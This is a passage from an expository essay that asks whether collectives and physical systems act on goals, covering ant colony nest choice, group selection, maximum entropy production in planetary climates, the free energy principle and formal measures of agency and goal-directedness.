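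An ant's choices can vary from one trial to the next, so the test has to use frequencies. Suppose an ant picks nest A in 50 trials out of 100 and nest B in the other 50. Even if a different utility function governs each trial, adding a decoy can't make the ant pick either nest more often, because A can't become the favourite in a trial where B already ranks above it, and vice versa. Economists call this condition regularity. If the ant now picks A in 65 trials out of 100, no mixture of utility functions fits, unless the decoy itself changed them.

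*Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) found that decoys did not change whole colonies' preferences in this kind of choice. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared colonies with lone ants. Lone ants chose A and B about equally often without a decoy, but favoured whichever nest's decoy was present. The colonies kept the same preferences throughout.

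The decoys swayed the lone ants, so it seems less likely that the experiment found no effect in the colonies just because it was too small. It could still have missed a shift of a few per cent.

Colonies also choose better than lone ants when there are many options. A lone ant usually picks the good nest when offered one good and one poor, but with four of each she does little better than chance. Colonies choose equally well in both cases.

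### Choosing without comparing

Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one site, so she has nothing to compare it with. A lone ant has to visit several and compare them, which is when a decoy can distort her choice. The University of Bristol reports an experiment in which colonies chose between a poor nest nearby and a good one further away. Few ants compared the two. Of those that visited the near nest first, 41 per cent switched to the far one, and when ants switched quickly, the colony ended up in the good nest.

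Robinson, Franks and colleagues showed in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011) that a very simple rule could produce this result. Each scout accepts a nest that meets her own fixed standard and otherwise keeps searching. Out of 100 scouts, 80 might accept the good nest, and 40 of those might also accept the poor one. If half of each group finds each nest first, the 40 less demanding scouts split evenly between the nests, while the other 40 all end up at the good nest, some after rejecting the poor one. The good nest then has 60 supporters and the poor nest 20, so the quorum rule selects the good nest.

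Under this rule, a nest's score is the number of ants that would accept it. The score doesn't depend on which other nests are available, so ranking nests by score can't produce a cycle, even if the ants disagree about which features matter. The colony avoids Arrow's theorem for much the same reason as a committee that grades its options instead of ranking them. A decoy could still affect the choice, because it might attract some ants that would otherwise have settled in the nest it resembles. That would make the colony less likely to choose the similar nest, whereas decoys made lone ants more likely to choose it.

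The rule works only if the ants' standards vary. If all 100 scouts accepted both nests, the colony would split evenly. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found such variation among workers of another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options.

How long ants take to choose a nest gives separate evidence about how they choose. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, offered lone ants and colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* a good nest, a poor nest or both. The nests differed only in entrance size. Having two nests available should slow the choice if the ants compare them, but speed it up if the colony moves into whichever nest first gathers enough support.

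Suppose a colony takes either 100 or 200 minutes to move when only the good nest is available, and either 150 or 250 when only the poor one is, with equal chances. The averages are 150 and 200 minutes. If both nests are available, their times are independent and the colony moves to whichever takes less time, the average falls to 137.5 minutes. The colony then moves to the poor nest a quarter of the time, and only when that takes 150 minutes. Moves to the poor nest should therefore speed up the most, from an average of 200 minutes to 150.

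Sasaki and colleagues found that colonies decided faster with two nests than with one, and that the gain in speed came from moves to the poor nest. Lone ants took longer with two nests. Lone ants chose the poor nest in about 16 per cent of the two-nest trials and colonies in about 18 per cent, so neither was more accurate. Because colonies sometimes chose the poor nest, their choices can fit a utility function only on average.

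Another comparison, *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013), found that colonies did better than lone ants when the options were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was obvious.

### Collectives that fail the test

A distributed system can still choose inconsistently. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant, brainless cell that spreads over surfaces in search of food. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), it reliably picks the better of two options that differ in one respect, such as food concentration or light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which the slime mould avoids. Its choices between pairs were transitive, but adding a third, inferior food changed its preference between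 the other two, much as a decoy did for the lone ants.

Latty later worked with mathematicians on a general explanation. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups whose members tend to follow one another. If this tendency is too weak, the group never settles on an option, and if it is too strong, the option that gains an early lead by chance wins even if it is poor. The best strength depends on the number of options, so a strength that suits two food sources may not suit four. The group's preferences can therefore change when options are added, although every member follows the same rule as before. Nicolis and colleagues conclude that such apparent irrationality necessarily follows from positive feedback.

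*Temnothorax* colonies use positive feedback too, since each recruit may bring more. However, each ant that follows a tandem run inspects the nest before recruiting, which limits how far an early mistake can spread. The colonies' consistency depends on details like this, and small changes to other details can remove it. Lehue and Detrain (2020), in *Foraging through multiple nest holes*, gave colonies of *Myrmica rubra* two sugar solutions, one ten times as concentrated as the other. Colonies with one nest entrance favoured the richer solution more strongly than colonies with two entrances, which spread their foragers evenly between the solutions and consumed less sugar.

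A colony's ranking of nests can also depend on its past (path dependence). ASU News reports in *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* that colonies that had repeatedly chosen between nests differing only in brightness later gave brightness more weight relative to entrance size. In an experiment that Sulis describes, ants living in a good nest could inspect a mediocre one. When they later had to move, they avoided the familiar site, even if that meant accepting a worse one. We could count "seen before" as a feature of a nest, but the changing weights are harder to deal with. To predict the colony's next choice we have to know its history, just as we had to know how wealth was divided to predict what a market would buy.

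Individual animals show these failures too, and an ant colony can be more coherent than a single worm. Nematode worms have about 300 nerve cells each, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes three smells that they rank in a cycle, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The experimenters ruled out the possibility that the cycle came from combining different worms' rankings (a Condorcet cycle).

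### Helpers, cheats and group fitness

A consistent ranking of nests doesn't explain why colonies prefer dark ones. Biologists usually explain such preferences by natural selection, and many add that a colony is a superorganism whose traits serve its own reproduction. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out when this second claim is justified. They begin with an equation by George Price that splits the effect of selection into selection between groups and selection within them.

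In the following example, helpers give up some of their own offspring so that everyone in their group has more.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 3 | 1 |
| Cheats | 1 | 3 |
| Offspring per helper | 4 | 2 |
| Offspring per cheat | 6 | 4 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 18 | 14 |

Group 1 has more helpers and more offspring, so selection between groups would raise the share of helpers by about 3 percentage points. But cheats do better than helpers in both groups, and selection within groups lowers the share by about 9 points. Overall, the share of helpers falls from 50 per cent to just under 44. Anyone who assumed that groups evolve to maximise their output would wrongly expect it to rise.

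The result reverses if every group consists of four copies of one individual. Under the same rules, each member of a group of helpers has five offspring and each member of a group of cheats has three. Selection has no variation to act on within groups, so helping spreads.

Gardner and Grafen treat each group as an agent whose strategy is its set of traits and whose objective is its expected reproductive success. They look for six links between this picture and the genetics. For example, if every group is doing as well as possible, no gene should be expected to become more or less common, and no rare new variant should spread. Conversely, if the population is stable and no new variant could spread, every group should be doing as well as possible.

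All six links hold for groups of clones. Four hold if group members differ genetically but competition between them is completely suppressed, so that all have the same expected number of offspring. The other two fail because an improvement may need several new types in the same group. If a better nest needs one ant that digs and another that guards the entrance, a rare digger in a group with no guards doesn't help. When members can both differ and compete, none of the links is guaranteed.

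These links are about what a group's traits are for, and a group may still fall short of its best. They therefore resemble the design claim more than the choice claim, with selection in place of a designer. A preference for dark nests can help the colony reproduce even if an experimenter can build a dark nest that harms it.

Clones are a poor model of an ant colony, where a queen lays the eggs and workers do most of the other work. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the proof to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. The six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. Since workers leave no offspring, selection can act on their genes only if the queen carries copies of them, so her relatedness to the workers can be low but must be above zero.

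All six links fail if workers reproduce or the colony has several queens. Twyman and Gardner add that a single queen fully monopolises reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants, so most insect societies do not strictly qualify. Gardner and Grafen do not consider this a serious problem, because the theory of individual organisms also rests on assumptions that no species meets exactly. They would call a colony a maximiser if competition within it has a negligible effect on the traits in question. Nest choice is a good candidate for such a trait, because nearly every ant benefits from a sound nest.

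### Daughters, sons and policing

Even sterile workers and their queen can disagree over the sex of the colony's offspring. In ants, bees and wasps, females grow from fertilised eggs and have two sets of genes, while males grow from unfertilised eggs and have one. A queen passes half her genes to each son and each daughter. If she mated once, all her daughters received the same genes from their father and share half of what they received from her, so a worker's relatedness to a sister is ¾. A brother has none of her father's genes, so her relatedness to him is only ¼.

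In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare worked out what this implies. Assume that a young queen takes as many resources to raise as a male, and that colonies in the population raise x young queens for each male. A male can then expect x mates. An extra young queen is worth ¾ to the workers and an extra male is worth x × ¼, so the workers are indifferent between the two when x = 3 and do best with three young queens to every male. For their mother, the values are ½ and x × ½, so she is indifferent when x = 1 and does best with equal numbers.

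Trivers and Hare reported female-to-male ratios closer to 3:1 than to 1:1 in ants with one queen, though critics questioned their data and proposed other causes. The theoretical conflict between queen and workers doesn't depend on those data. A colony that gave the queen's and the workers' interests equal weight would raise five young queens for every three males, but the weights would only describe how much control each side has. Twyman and Gardner leave this conflict out of their model and warn that it can harm a colony even in traits on which its members' interests agree.

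Workers in many species can also lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is ½, so she would rather raise him than a brother. Whether she should tolerate other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. The figures in the table are for queens whose mates each father the same number of daughters.

| Queen's mates | Relatedness to a sister | To a brother | To another worker's son | Young queens per male that suit the workers |
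|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

If the queen mated with more than two males, a worker is more closely related to her brothers than to other workers' sons, so workers gain by destroying one another's eggs. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers do police one another in this way, which suppresses competition almost completely. Policing is therefore stronger where workers are less closely related, and lower relatedness also narrows the dispute over the sex ratio.

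Gardner and Grafen reject the idea that a colony polices its workers for its own good, because a colony becomes a maximiser only after something has suppressed the competition inside it. Policing helps to unify the colony, so the colony's unity can't explain how policing began. The interests of individual workers can explain it, and these may differ from the colony's.

### Does selection maximise anything?

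Some critics object to the whole approach, arguing that natural selection does not always raise average fitness. In the example of the helpers and cheats, each individual would leave five offspring in a population of helpers and only three in a population of cheats, yet if groups keep forming at random, selection moves the average towards three. Selection also does not always arrive at the best available type. Where carrying two different versions of a gene is better than carrying two copies of either, the best type can't breed true, so the population never consists of it alone.

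*The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) bases its defence on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, by making some genes more common while the environment stays the same, and that part is never negative. In the example, cheating would raise fitness if everyone still received as much help as before. As cheats spread, there is less help to receive, and Fisher counted such losses as a worsening of the environment. Drivers on Braess's new road imposed losses on one another in the same way.

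I think this reply succeeds, but the claim that remains is narrower. Selection can shape a colony as if to maximise its own success, given what its rivals do, without making colonies in general more successful. The model in *Capturing the superorganism* even holds average reproductive success constant in every generation. If all colonies evolve to fight harder over territory, they may all be very well adapted and still be worse off than before.

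Human society falls well short of the conditions for being this kind of maximiser. People are not clones, apart from identical twins, and nearly everyone can have children, though some have many more than others. Laws and customs partly restrain competition. Taxes narrow differences in wealth, courts punish theft, and rules of monogamy stop a few men from having most of the wives. But the people who enforce these restraints have interests of their own, as do the honeybees that eat each other's eggs. Small groups can come closer for a while. The crew of a lifeboat in a storm will mostly survive or drown together, so each member can do little for himself except by helping the whole crew.

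Humanity as a whole has no rival groups, so the part of Price's equation that makes groups into maximisers is zero. People could still copy the ants' method of deciding. For example, examiners could each mark a few scripts against a fixed standard without comparing them. This method can give an institution a consistent ranking if its members roughly agree on what is good. The ants agree about nests because they will all live in the one they choose, and few human decisions affect everyone so equally.

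## The Earth's climate and the search for a physical principle

Like humanity as a whole, the Earth's climate has no rivals, but a law of physics could still make it a maximiser. Some scientists have proposed that large systems maximise a quantity we can define without reference to anyone's preferences. Such a proposal is useful only if it makes predictions and specifies whether the maximum applies to the whole system or to its parts. Even then, a system that fits the proposal might not be acting on a preference.

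One of these proposals began with the climate. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat towards the poles. This flow is turbulent, so nobody can calculate its size from first principles. In 1975 the Australian physicist Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into ten bands and looked for a quantity whose maximum or minimum would give a realistic flow. His model matched the observed climate when the flow of heat produced entropy as fast as possible. *Entropy production rates of the climate* (2020) describes a broad search in which Paltridge, in his own words, "stumbled upon" this result.

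Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and so become less able to do work. When heat flows at a rate F from a warm body to a cold one, the warm body loses entropy at a rate of F/T_warm and the cold body gains it at a rate of F/T_cold, where T is temperature. The gain is larger because T_cold is lower, and the difference is the rate at which the flow produces entropy.

### Heat flow between two boxes

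Lorenz (2025), in *The Lucky Engine*, uses a model with only two regions. A warm box absorbs 300 watts of sunlight per square metre, a cold box absorbs 170, and F watts flow from the first to the second. Each box radiates σT⁴, where T is in kelvin and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). In a steady state, each box radiates as much as it receives:

σT_warm⁴ = 300 − F

σT_cold⁴ = 170 + F

The flow produces entropy at a rate of F(1/T_cold − 1/T_warm). The table gives this rate in milliwatts per square metre per kelvin.

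| Heat flow F | Warm box (K) | Cold box (K) | Difference (K) | Entropy production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269.7 | 234.0 | 35.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 267.4 | 237.4 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 265.1 | 240.6 | 24.5 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 262.2 | 244.3 | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 257.7 | 249.6 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 65 | 253.7 | 253.7 | 0 | 0 |

At F = 0 no heat moves, and at F = 65 the boxes are equally warm, so neither flow produces entropy. In between, entropy production is roughly proportional to F × (65 − F), which peaks about halfway. At the peak, the flow is about a quarter of the difference in absorbed sunlight, and the temperature difference is about half what it would be without any flow. The hypothesis therefore predicts that if the cold box absorbed 190 watts instead of 170, the flow would fall to about 27.

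*Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle* (2013) calls the agreement between Paltridge's model and observations striking, but adds that the model contains many ad hoc assumptions and empirical coefficients. Paltridge's search for a quantity that matched also weakens the evidence, because a researcher who tries 20 quantities, each with a 5 per cent chance of matching by luck, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one match. The poleward flow may also be easy to match, because other global constraints already limit the shape it can take (*Vertical Temperature Profiles at Maximum Entropy Production*, 2013).

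### Titan and Mars

A better test is to apply the same quantity to planets Paltridge had not used to choose it. According to *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021), Rodgers argued in 1976 that a model with so little physics should work on other planets too, but would clearly fail on Mercury or Mars. In *Titan, Mars and Earth* (2001), Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues tried a two-box model on Mars and on Saturn's moon Titan.

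Titan has a thick, slowly rotating atmosphere, which should mix heat very well. If heat transport increased with the mass of the atmosphere, the poles would be only about 0.01 K colder than the equator. Lorenz, in *Entropy Production in the Planetary Context*, reports an observed difference of about 3 K, as maximum entropy production predicts. He warns that Titan's upper atmosphere may have affected the reading.

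Lorenz finds that the total flow of heat on Mars is about as large as the hypothesis requires if he counts the heat carried by carbon dioxide frost. Carbon dioxide freezes onto the winter pole at about 150 K, which releases heat there, and turns back into gas when the sun returns. Without this heat, Mars would seem to be a counterexample, because its thin atmosphere should carry very little heat and models with a very small flow reproduce most of its climate. He argues that scientists who knew nothing about the frost could have used the hypothesis to predict that something on Mars was carrying the heat.

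Of the climate evidence, this comes closest to showing a planet pursuing a goal, because frost seems to make up for the heat that the thin air can't carry. However, carbon dioxide would freeze at that temperature whether or not the result was close to a maximum. To show that the match isn't a coincidence, we would need several planets with different gases and freezing points, all with a total heat flow near the maximum. Venus doesn't help, because the hypothesis and the usual scaling by pressure predict much the same temperatures there.

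### The search for a proof

In 2003 and 2005 the physicist Roderick Dewar published an apparent proof of the hypothesis. He used information theory, in which the best prediction assumes the least beyond the known constraints. Paltridge, Farquhar and Cuntz say in *Maximum entropy production, cloud feedback, and climate change* (2007) that the proof revived interest in Paltridge's model.

Grinstein and Linsker argued in 2007 that the proof's key assumptions hold only for systems very close to equilibrium, and Dewar conceded the point in 2009. The Earth, which the Sun heats continually, is far from equilibrium. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, found that the derivations he examined led to principles different from Paltridge's, one of which minimises entropy production. Dewar has since treated the hypothesis as a method of inference that observations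 can't refute. This exposes it to the objection that a function which fits any behaviour can't explain why a system behaves one way rather than another.

In *The Lucky Engine*, Lorenz proposes a simpler explanation based on counting. Heat can travel by many kinds of motion, from ocean currents to small eddies. In a steady state, friction uses up mechanical energy as fast as the heat flow generates it, and a large amount of friction can be divided among these motions in more ways than a small amount. For example, 2 units of friction can be divided among ten kinds of motion in 55 ways, and 8 units in 24,310 ways. If a climate is equally likely to be in any of these combinations, its friction will usually be near the maximum.

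The explanation assumes that the laws of fluid motion do not favour some combinations over others, but they may. It also requires at least one possible kind of motion with friction low enough to reach the maximum, and a thin atmosphere or fast rotation may rule this out. Lorenz accepts that the hypothesis "has yet to find a secure footing".

If he is right, a planet near its maximum is like a shuffled pack of cards, which is nearly always jumbled because most orders of the cards are jumbled. Nobody thinks the pack prefers to be that way. A utility function could still fit the behaviour of a climate whose flow was at the maximum for every amount of sunlight, but saying that the climate acted on a preference would add nothing to the explanation from counting combinations.

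### Where the hypothesis fails

The climate does not follow the pattern reliably enough even for that. Vertical flows account for most of the entropy that heat flows produce on Earth. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* cites several studies in which maximising this production gave impossible results, such as layers of air that destroy entropy. When a researcher doubled the carbon dioxide in Paltridge's model, the poles hardly warmed, because the model left out the extra sunlight that the ground absorbs as ice melts. The review concludes that the validity and usefulness of the hypothesis "remain aspirational".

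Critics also object that the hypothesis leaves out a planet's size and speed of rotation. Jupp and Cox added simple winds and rotation to the two-box model and got the same results for the Earth, Mars and Titan, provided the atmosphere could carry enough heat. But they let surface friction take whatever value the maximum required. On a real planet, friction depends partly on the positions of mountains and oceans, which the winds do not change.

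Each year, the ground is usually warmest some weeks after the sunlight is strongest, but an earlier model that maximised entropy production had almost no delay. Labarre, Paillard and Dubrulle (2020), in *A Maximum Entropy Production Hypothesis for Time Varying Climate Problems*, obtained a realistic delay by maximising entropy production only for the fast, turbulent heat flows and using an ordinary equation for heat moving slowly through the ground. This makes the hypothesis more accurate, but it now covers only some of the climate's heat flows.

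### Which entropy, and whose

The prediction also depends on which entropy we count. The physicist Christopher Essex objected in 1984 that Paltridge had left out radiation. Sunlight carries little entropy for its energy, and a planet produces a great deal of it when it absorbs sunlight and radiates the energy as heat. In the two-box model, the flow between the boxes accounts for only about half a per cent of the total. The total rises until F reaches 65, so a planet that maximised it would be equally warm everywhere. The main reason for choosing Paltridge's narrower quantity is that it fits the Earth much better.

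Maximising production in each part of a planet can give a different result from maximising it over the whole planet. Suppose the tropics would be 60 K warmer than the poles if no heat flowed, with a middle region halfway between them. If we choose the flows across both borders to maximise total production, the difference shrinks to about 30 K. If we instead choose each flow to maximise production at its own border, taking the other flow as given, the difference shrinks only to about 40 K and total production is about 11 per cent lower. A larger flow across one border would increase the temperature difference, and therefore production, at the other, but this gain is left out when each flow is chosen separately, just as a driver choosing a route ignores the delay he causes to others.

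Supporters have extended the hypothesis to river networks, living things and economies, where the choice of system is even less obvious. A city is part of a river basin, a national economy and the biosphere. The hypothesis doesn't determine which of these should produce entropy as fast as possible, and they can't all do so if their maxima conflict.

### Keeping options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a different quantity, the variety of futures open to a system. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes their "causal entropic force" as a push towards states from which more paths are available. For example, suppose a robot on a row of five squares moves one square left or right at each step. It has four two-step paths from the middle square, three from the squares beside it and two from either end. The force therefore pushes the robot towards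 the middle.

The paper applies the idea to groups by treating all the final options as equally likely. If one branch of a path leads to one feeding site and the other to three, about three quarters of the animals should take the second branch. An experimenter can make this prediction before releasing any animals.

The robot moves to the middle only because the ends of the row block some of its moves. On an endless row, every square has four two-step paths, so there is no push. *Comment* (Kappen, 2013) shows that there is also no push whenever time passes in steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. If time is continuous, the paths have to be measured against some reference process, and Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify one.

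The number of options also depends on how far ahead we look. One road may have many side streets that all end at a wall after five minutes, while another has no turnings for ten minutes and then reaches a city. The first road offers more options over five minutes, but the second offers more over an hour. Anyone testing the idea must fix this time horizon beforehand.

Counting a group's options can also give a different answer from counting each member's. Suppose two neighbours can build a bridge only if both promise to keep working until it is finished. The promise reduces what each can do alone this month, but the finished bridge lets them both reach the far bank. A force based on each neighbour's own options over the next month would push them away from the promise, while one based on the pair's options over ten years would push them towards it.

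A system that obeyed the rule would be closer to having a preference than a planet is, because the rule gives every state a score and the system would move towards higher scores. But the score doesn't depend on what the options are worth. A hungry animal following the rule would choose the branch with three feeding sites over the branch with one, even if it knew that the three were empty and the one was full. A shopper would never spend her last coin, because keeping it would leave her more things she could buy. People usually keep options open because they expect to want one of them, so the rule is better described as a means to many goals than as a goal.

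### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is broader still, because its supporters apply it to all self-organising systems. It treats each system as a model of its surroundings that keeps its surprise low. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability, under the model, of what the system senses. It is 0.01 for a sensation with a probability of 99 per cent and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1 per cent. Free energy is easier to calculate than surprise and is never lower than it, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low.

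In this general form, the principle seems to redescribe anything that persists. A limpet may spend 99 days out of 100 on its rock. If we take the probabilities from those frequencies, staying has a surprise of 0.01 and leaving 4.6, so the limpet minimises surprise by staying. But this only restates that limpets are usually on their rocks, and a limpet that wandered every day would minimise surprise by wandering. Like a utility function, the principle makes predictions only when someone specifies the model in advance.

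Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, specify such a model for simulated animals that move in groups, like fish in a school. Each fish senses how far away its neighbours are and how quickly that distance is changing, and expects the distance to settle at a fixed value. It turns towards its neighbours if they drift off and away from them if they come too close. Although no rule makes the fish swim in the same direction, groups of 50 swam together, circled a common centre or milled about in disorder, depending on what the fish assumed about their senses.

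In another experiment, some fish in a group of 30 could also sense a target, and expected their distance from it to shrink to zero. The group reached the target more often when more fish could sense it. The group broke up if the fish put too little trust in what they sensed of their neighbours, and ignored those that could sense the target if the fish put too much trust in it. The model therefore predicts that animals do best with a moderate level of trust, which biologists could check. Heins and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to real animals, and call their results a proof of concept.

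Each simulated fish has something very like a preference. Its expected distance is a set point, like a thermostat's, and how much it trusts each sense determines how much it will give up on one expectation to satisfy another. With a fixed model, ln p is a utility function over sensations. Conversely, we can turn any utility function over a finite list of sensations into probabilities by making each sensation's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. So saying that an animal minimises surprise adds nothing, by itself, to saying that it maximises some utility.

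The two descriptions no longer match when the fish can learn, because the fish can also reduce surprise by changing what they expect. Heins and colleagues let the fish revise one assumption about how smoothly sensory errors vary, which made the group respond more strongly to a disturbance. They note that the fish could in theory revise any part of the model. A fish that had lost its school could then come to expect distant neighbours and would stop trying to get back. Its next move would depend on its history, as an ant colony's choice of nest can.

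In these simulations, each fish reduces its own free energy. The school as a whole has none, and the results need not add up to any goal for the group. Suppose two fish swim round a large pond, and the one behind expects a gap of 1 metre while the one in front expects 3. The fish behind closes the gap to 1 metre, the fish in front swims ahead until it is 3 metres again, and so on. After a lap they are back where they started, although every move reduced the surprise of the fish that made it. Each fish follows the principle exactly, but the pair maximises nothing, as when Bob follows Alice from road to road.

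## How to test whether a group-level goal explains anything

A school of fish can look purposeful even when only its members have goals, so we need a way to decide when to attribute a goal to the group. List and Pettit applied Daniel Dennett's account of agency to committees. Dennett calls treating a system as a rational agent the *intentional stance*. The alternative is the *physical stance*, in which we predict the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. He thinks a goal is worth attributing if it lets us predict the system's behaviour better than the alternatives do for the same effort.

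*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The go-playing program AlphaGo includes a neural network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

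### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* model specifies how a system responds to what it senses. Under an *agent* model, the system has a specified goal and usually takes the best action towards it. Each model gives the observed behaviour some probability. If we start with even odds, then by Bayes's rule the final odds equal the ratio of these probabilities. For example, if the agent model gives each of ten observed moves a probability of 0.9 and the device model gives each 0.5, the final odds are 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, in favour of the agent model.

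They tried the method on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it, while in the agent models it aims for one of the balloons. The odds in the table follow from the reported probabilities.

| What the triangle does | Better model | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
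| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device model won by about a trillion to 1 against agents with a fixed goal, but lost by an even larger margin to agents that could change goals. The result depends on which goals the observer allows. An observer who let a collective change its goal at every step could explain anything it did. Orseau and colleagues therefore make each change of goal improbable, which lowers the score of a model that needs many changes.

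A fair comparison also has to penalise complicated models. One method is to halve a model's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. But if computing time isn't penalised, a device model can include a program that works out the best action for any goal. It can then match any agent model using only a fixed number of extra bits, so the agent model's advantage can never exceed that number. Penalising computing time as well restores much of the advantage, because working out what a goal requires can take a great deal of calculation.

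### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. An observer who looked only at the rock's actual behaviour might wrongly conclude that it was trying to stop the water.

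One of their examples is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses three quarters of the time, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse does best to choose right, which gives it a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. After enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will choose left, but one that only has a habit of choosing right will keep choosing right.

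A further change can test whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake or only as a means to cheese. If the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up, it will keep adapting to the ice if it values the square itself and stop if it cares only about cheese.

The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent.

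### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. They assume that a system pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × the option's expected utility). If β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system almost always picks the best option. MEG is the improvement over random guessing at the value of β that predicts best:

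MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(choice) − log₂(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options and p_β(choice) is the probability the model assigned to the option the system chose. For a series of choices, we add up the improvements. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9. Each correct choice scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and each mistake scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that was right 80 per cent of the time would score 0.28 bits, and one that was always right would score 1.

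MacDermott and colleagues score a system only on outcomes other than its own actions, which avoids the old problem of a utility function that fits any behaviour. For example, a mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time and scores 0. If the utility function could reward going left for its own sake, the same mouse would get the highest possible score.

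Easy goals also earn low scores. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the score of the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more behaviours would have succeeded. Surviving until next year is a similarly easy goal for a society, because most of what people do is compatible with it.

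### Why several goals fit the same behaviour

We cannot tell which goal a system has even from a high score. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many goals make the same behaviour optimal, including complete indifference, under which every action is equally good. MEG rules out indifference because indifference predicts nothing, but MEG gives the same score to a mouse that always reaches the cheese and one that always avoids it.

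A means can also look like an end. Suppose a market affects how well people are fed only through the amount of bread it supplies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a system's choices fit some goal about the means (bread) at least as well as any goal about the end (nutrition). Kenton's method could distinguish the two goals, but only by making bread stop nourishing people and checking whether the market still supplied it.

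Mistakes also make a group's goal hard to identify. Suppose a town council builds a road that makes everyone's journey longer. The council may have wanted shorter journeys and planned badly, or wanted longer ones and planned well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. An observer has to add some assumption about what the system is likely to want or how well it plans. We usually assume that other people want roughly what we would want in their place, but we have no similar starting point for a market or a planet-wide network.

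### A goal for the group or only for its members

The states of a group's members determine the state of the group, so a complete model of the members could predict everything that a group-level goal predicts. MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, but a goal attributed to a market may predict the market's behaviour better than random guessing simply because the traders have goals. We should therefore compare a group-level goal with the best available model of the members.

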